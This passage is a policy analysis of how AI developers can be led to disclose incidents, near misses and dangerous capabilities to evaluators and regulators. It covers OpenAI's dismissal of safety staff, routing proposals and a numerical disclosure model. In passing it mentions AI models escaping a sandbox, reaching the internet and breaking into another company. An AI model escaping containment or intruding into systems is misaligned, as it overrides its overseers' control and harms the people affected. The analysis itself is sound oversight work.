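Embedded evaluators should raise p for events that leave no trace outside a company, much as visiting inspectors do at nuclear plants. But the developer still decides which evaluators to admit and can negotiate what they may disclose. An evaluator that could report any finding directly to a prosecutor would be a strong check, but developers would have a reason to show it less. If its contract let it speak only with the developer's consent, the evaluator would learn more, but overseers might hear none of what it learned.

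### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

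OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific violations.

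The researchers describe their dismissals differently. Korbak said OpenAI explained verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed Korbak over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the stated reason was opening an executive's email. By Wang's account, the company had granted access to the email for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked. Balesni, who had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other companies, believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

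In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. They denied leaking information to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's models. They also feared that the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing auditors' access.

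Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, staff who deal with evaluators have learned that they can lose their jobs over a mistake about sensitive information, without learning exactly what the mistake was. That alone could make them more guarded, but the only evidence that it has is the impression of three people who had just lost their jobs. One of their fears has not come true so far, since OpenAI signed METR up for embedded assessments six weeks later.

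Much of the candour in a voluntary disclosure comes from conversations like Korbak's with METR, in which a researcher explains what the logs mean and which results look odd. If every such conversation has to go through a lawyer, a company can fully honour its agreement with an evaluator and still tell the evaluator much less.

### Writing less down and telling fewer people

Stronger protection for whistleblowers, or more sharing of what they say, could lead a developer to tell fewer of its staff about incidents, because it has more to gain from secrecy when it fears they will talk. In the earlier example, 20 people knew about a near miss and the expected penalty for silence was 33, so the developer disclosed it. If only five had known, the expected penalty would have been about 10 and the developer would have stayed silent.

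Companies that fear outside scrutiny may also keep fewer written records. In *United States v. Google* (2024), the antitrust case about internet search, the judge described how Google had for years deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. It had also trained staff to avoid words that might interest antitrust lawyers. The judge was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google feared courts and regulators more than leaks, but the same habits would leave a whistleblower with less written evidence.

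The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could learn about new models in development, partly because it feared foreign spies. Such limits can be a sensible security measure, but they can also leave fewer people able to notice a problem. Nobody seems to have measured whether whistleblower laws make companies more secretive internally.

Secrecy also harms the developer, because a company that tells fewer people about its near misses will repeat more of them. At OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July attack never learned how significant the May escape was.

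California's law gives developers a reason to tell their staff more. Employees who reasonably believe that their company has missed the 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger can go to the Attorney General. LawAI points out that a company can prevent mistaken tips by telling employees that it has reported.

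## Rules for passing a disclosure on

Reports from developers, employees and evaluators can all reach the same few agencies, and existing laws mostly let officials decide which agency sees what. Since 2024, researchers have proposed more specific rules, but they disagree about how widely a disclosure should be shared.

### Proposals for routing AI disclosures

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a single US government office, the coordinator, to receive reports of dangerous abilities in AI models, such as skill at designing pathogens or attacking power grids. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed the structure from cybersecurity, where a coordinator tells the people who can fix a software flaw about it before the public finds out.

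Anyone who found such an ability, whether a developer, an evaluator or an independent researcher, could report it to the coordinator. Its staff would sort the reports and send the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. Each kind of danger would have a working group. The health department would lead the one on biological weapons, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would lead the one on hacking. The coordinator would handle models that act autonomously, because no existing agency clearly covers them. Reports of a threat that could kill hundreds of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

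The plan is clearer about defence than about enforcement. O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to be able to report without risking regulatory liability, and suggested the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a model. But the protections they list mostly concern trade secrets and reputation. They would put the Justice Department in the working groups for any matter that might lead to prosecution, and the coordinator could send a report to a whole group at once. A developer that feared it had broken the law would therefore have to assume that q, the chance of a referral, was close to 1.

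They also left open where to put the office. One candidate was the testing institute that later became CAISI, partly because it belongs to a standards agency that doesn't regulate anyone. Another was the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already received some reports of this kind. But the bureau also administers export controls, the power that the Commerce Department used against Claude Fable 5 two years later.

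*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes "differential disclosure", in which the information a developer shares depends on who receives it. A developer would describe its training runs only to government. It would share accounts of incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards with government, independent experts and other developers that contribute information of their own. A report on a near miss would explain what the model did but leave out its architecture and training data. A developer could also tell only some agencies about a dangerous capability.

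Rivals and experts could get a version of the disclosure without the developer's name, but agencies would get the name. This protects a developer better from competitors than from enforcers, because the possible recipients include the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Federal Trade Commission, which can both impose penalties. Kolt and colleagues recommend a safe harbour from liability but do not work out its terms. They also leave open whether a date or a level of risk should trigger a report.

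Lennart Heim, who worked on that paper, later wrote the study of nine industries with Kevin Wei. They compare designs but don't settle on one for AI. They suggest that a government may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for punishing companies. For severe incidents, a company could file a short first report and add details after investigating. They also found that researchers agreed authorities should not punish people for reporting their own near misses. They leave policymakers to decide who can see the data. Separate systems would not protect those who report if an enforcer could search the one meant for learning.

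Arnold and Llerena argue for wider sharing. They reason that a developer has already borne most of the cost once it has produced a report, so the public loses if the report sits in a state agency that lacks the authority or expertise to act on it. They especially criticize state rules that restrict sharing internal-use assessments, which they consider one of the most likely sources of information about national security. They would send important findings to governors, legislatures, federal agencies and close allies if the recipients kept them confidential.

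The argument about cost assumes that the report's content is fixed. A developer that expects many agencies to read its next assessment may put less in it, or test less. Arnold and Llerena anticipate some of this and would let companies combine and anonymise reports. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies could not avoid bad findings by doing poor assessments. But they do not say what a capable authority that is also an enforcer may do with a report, and confidentiality alone would not stop it from using the report against the developer.

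*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets the person who finds a flaw choose who hears about it. The software turns one form into a report that a researcher can send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, or keep private. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built it after surveying 12 existing reporting systems, only three of which accepted anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The software handles flaws in AI models already in use, so in the model described earlier, it mainly raises p, the chance that overseers hear of a problem from someone other than the developer.

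### What governments have adopted

No US law has created the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The closest federal counterpart is Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, whose members include developers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). But Gold Eagle routes reports of software flaws, so a report that a model had learned to design pathogens would not belong there.

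CAISI has taken on part of the coordinator's role, though no statute assigns it. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* describes CAISI as the government's main point of contact for the AI industry and reports that it had completed more than 40 pre-release model evaluations. No published rule specifies which results it must pass on or keep to itself.

The state laws contain more of the 2024 proposals, though legislators may not have taken them from these papers. The laws require reports, exempt them from public-records requests, protect some whistleblowers and let officials share reports with other governments. California's mix of published safety frameworks and confidential summaries of internal use also resembles differential disclosure. None of the laws includes the safe harbour or requires officials to send developers anything useful in return.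 So the states adopted the proposals that help pass information on, but few of those meant to make developers willing to provide it.

### Who hears first and when the report moves on

A developer will probably say more to a body that cannot punish it. Another reason to prefer such a body, according to Wei and Heim, is that regulators may not want to collect reports that make their own work look bad. But a body with no authority may be able to do little about what it learns. Kolt and colleagues want recipients to have good security, technical skill, independence and the power to respond. The power to respond is the most likely of these to frighten developers, so it may be better for one body to receive reports and another to act on them, with a rule for when the first passes a report to the second.

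Severity is an obvious trigger for passing a disclosure on, since the worst findings concern the most people. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a standard like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by the response they need, from "track" to "act". They warned that officials would have to agree on what the ratings meant, because one might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more. But a severity trigger makes q highest for the findings a developer most wants to hide.

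Under an urgency rule, an overseer would pass a report on only if another body could prevent harm by acting soon. A flaw that could have killed thousands is severe, but it is no longer urgent once the developer has fixed it. Other developers then need to learn from the flaw, but only an enforcer has much use for the company's name.

A consent rule keeps q at zero unless the developer agrees to a transfer. This encourages the developer to ask for help, but also lets it withhold a warning from people who could have protected themselves. One compromise is to pass the disclosure on after a set time. Software researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Under such a rule, the developer knows that its report will be passed on but can fix the problem first. A 90-day delay would be too long in an emergency, or for a model due for release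 next week.

### What the next body receives and what it owes in return

Removing names from a disclosure does little harm when the next body only needs a warning. A hospital with vulnerable software doesn't need to know which company's model found the flaw. But an enforcer can do little with a report that names nobody. De-identified reports therefore suit defenders and other developers, although Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may recognise a company from the tests it ran. In the nuclear industry, national systems reduce this risk by passing on to the international system only what applies more generally.

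If overseers do share names, the developer needs to know what the recipient may do with them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting the contracts that the Department of Homeland Security uses to exchange information with companies and other agencies. A contract could list the permitted uses and the consequences for an agency that breaks the terms, and officials could sign one without waiting for Congress. But it would bind only those who signed it, so a developer's agreement with CISA would not stop a state attorney general from demanding the same logs. A statute can bind more agencies, but it could also protect a reckless company, so most existing restrictions have exceptions for serious misconduct.

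The rules could also require officials to tell a developer when they pass on its report. Notice lets the company correct mistakes before another agency acts on them. It also gives developers evidence about q, so an institute that rarely passes on reports can earn a reputation for discretion. But a company that learns of an investigation might delete its logs. A rule could let officials delay notice when they have grounds to fear that, and require them to publish yearly totals of transfers, including those the developers haven't yet been told about. Neither O'Brien's group nor Kolt's proposed this kind of notice.

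An overseer can raise b, the benefit of disclosure, by sending back something useful, such as a diagnosis or warnings from other companies. Experience on the railways suggests developers may lose interest without this. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation reporting system and also had NASA run it, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railway companies took part, and that some left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a recipient that pilots trusted was not enough to make railway companies join. Protection from lawsuits may not be enough either, since the US government's automated system for sharing cyber threats lost most of its outside participants despite offering it.

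Useful replies require staff. O'Brien and colleagues budgeted $8 million a year for a coordinator with 15 employees handling 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. That might be enough for reports of dangerous capabilities, but not for near misses if developers reported even a tenth of the tens of thousands of episodes they were reviewing in September. Kolt and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to make sharing worthwhile, in which only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. But a start-up with nothing to report would not hear about a jailbreak that works on its own model, and its users would bear the risk.

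### Three cases under three rules

The effect of these choices depends on what the developer has to report. The following cases use the earlier model with invented numbers. In each, the developer faces a penalty of 100 if its concealment is discovered, and loses 4 from the first overseer's own response.

In the first case, a model escapes its sandbox and staff stop it before it does anything. Nobody outside could find out, so p is zero, and the developer values a testing institute's help at 10. In the second, tests show that an unreleased model can take over hospital networks. Dozens of employees have seen the results, so p is 0.2. An enforcer might block the release, so s, the loss it imposes, is 60. In the third, a model has broken into another company, which has called the police, so p is 0.6.

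A developer's report can reach an enforcer automatically, automatically but with limits on how the enforcer can use it, or only with the developer's consent. The use restriction bars fines but still allows temporary limits on a dangerous model, so even with the restriction, s is higher in the second case than in the other two. Under the consent rule, the developer refuses and q is zero. The rules apply only to the developer's own report, so overseers still share what victims and employees tell them, and p stays the same.

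| | Near miss known only inside the company | Dangerous capability before release | Incident with an outside victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure (p) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Benefit of telling (b) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Enforcer's cost (s), unrestricted | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Enforcer's cost (s), restricted | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of silence | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Cost of disclosure, automatic transfer | 34: stays silent | 58: stays silent | 42: discloses |
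| Cost of disclosure, automatic transfer with use restriction | 4: stays silent | 18: discloses | 12: discloses |
| Cost of disclosure, transfer only with consent | −6: discloses | −2: discloses | 2: discloses |

For the dangerous capability, the developer loses 4 + 60 − 6 = 58 by disclosing under automatic transfer, far more than the 20 it expects to lose by staying silent. The use restriction reduces the loss from disclosing to 4 + 20 − 6 = 18, slightly less than 20, so the developer discloses. It would still stay silent if it thought the chance of exposure was below 18%.

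The developer discloses in all three cases under the consent rule, but the rule only guarantees that the first overseer receives the information. That is enough for most near misses, because the institute can send other developers an anonymous warning and nobody else needs the full details. Automatic transfer with a use restriction is better for the dangerous capability, because under the consent rule the hospitals would remain exposed unless the developer let the institute tell someone who could help them.

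In the case with the outside victim, the developer discloses even if its report goes straight to an enforcer. A use restriction would save the developer 30 without producing any new information, and a consent rule would let it withhold facts from the police and the company it harmed. Unrestricted transfer is therefore the best of the three rules in this case, though it is the worst in the other two.

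If different cases have different rules, someone has to decide which rule applies, and a developer will want to call a dangerous capability a near miss. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies may report too little if they fear that a report will fall outside the legal protections, so an overseer that reclassified reports freely would also discourage reporting. An overseer could reduce the uncertainty by hearing only an outline first, then telling the developer which rule applied before it handed over details.

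A case can also become more serious over time. When OpenAI's models reached the internet in May 2026, the event looked like a near miss known only inside the company. After the July attack, it was part of an incident with a victim. If OpenAI had told a testing institute in May under a consent rule, and the protection had ended in July, the promise would have failed just when OpenAI needed it. The rule would work better if it kept protecting the May report but not anything the company did afterwards, such as continuing the tests without fixing the problem.

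### When other authorities need the report at once

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their plan with an example in which a developer discovers, partway through training, that its model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the finding, and federal agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

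This story depends on the developer reporting the finding while it could still have kept it secret. Other authorities needed the report early so they had time to prepare, but at that stage few outsiders could have revealed that the developer was withholding it. Under a strict consent rule, the report might reach the first overseer and go no further, but if it were transferred automatically, the developer might never send it.

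An **emergency exception** would let the first overseer pass on a report without consent when lives were at risk. Suppose the report then went to an enforcer that could use it without restriction. The developer would still disclose if it put the chance of this below 15% in the first case above, or below about 37% in the second. That chance is highest for the most dangerous findings, so the exception would deter developers from disclosing the findings it was meant to let overseers share.

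Attaching a use restriction to the exception would raise the limit for the near miss from 15% to 60%, and would lead the developer with the dangerous capability to disclose even if the overseer were certain to invoke the exception. Sending the report only to defenders might work as well, as long as they could not forward it to an enforcer.

If emergency transfers had to meet Ball and Frazier's requirement that an incident be imminent, that would reassure developers, but it would probably exclude O'Brien's example, in which the attack was a year away. Hospitals and power companies can need months to replace old software. An exception for dangerous capabilities should therefore depend on both how soon the attack may come and how long the defence will take.

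Under a **mandatory minimum report with protected extra detail**, the developer would have to send a short notice of what the model can do, which systems are at risk and when it plans to release the model. Anything else, such as its engineers' account of why a safeguard failed, would carry a use restriction. Wei and Heim, and Arnold and Llerena, both suggest a short first report, mainly so that companies can concentrate on the emergency, but it could also make them more candid.

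Suppose the notice alone exposes the developer to an enforcement cost of 15. A full account would bring help worth 6 but raise that cost to 60 if the enforcer could use everything in it, so the developer would send only the notice. If the law fully protected the extra detail, the enforcement cost would stay at 15, and the developer would send the full account to get the help.

The same approach could cover unreleased models more generally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list information that developers should give about models they use internally, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They intend the list partly for the private periodic reports that the state and EU rules require. Regulators could make a few items under each heading compulsory and protect the rest.

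Legislators would have to resist making more questions compulsory. Each one they add reduces the information that is protected, and the hospital cases show that courts may refuse to protect information that another law requires. The duty would also apply only once a developer recognised a dangerous capability, and O'Brien and colleagues found that many of their experts considered existing definitions too vague.

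**Penalties for concealment** discourage silence, but only in proportion to the chance of exposure. In the third case above, the existing penalty of 100 is more than enough to make the developer accept automatic transfer. In the second, the penalty would have to exceed 290. In the first, even with a 2% chance that an employee would reveal the near miss, the penalty would have to exceed 1,700 for the developer to report it to an enforcer.

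Such a penalty would be hard to justify for an event that harmed nobody, and it could backfire. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. O'Brien and colleagues would combine sanctions with checks that reports are complete, and they mention placing government auditors inside each frontier company as one option. If auditors raised the chance of discovering the near miss from 2% to 10%, the necessary penalty would fall from 1,700 to 340.

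A use restriction would further reduce the penalty needed. The developer would then lose only 4 by reporting the near miss, so a penalty just above 200 for hiding it would be enough even at a 2% chance of exposure, and one above 40 would be enough if auditors raised the chance to 10%. The penalty for hiding an event can therefore be fairly modest if the law also limits the penalty for reporting it. If the developer is sure that nobody will find out, no penalty will change its decision, and of the three rules, it would report only under the consent rule.
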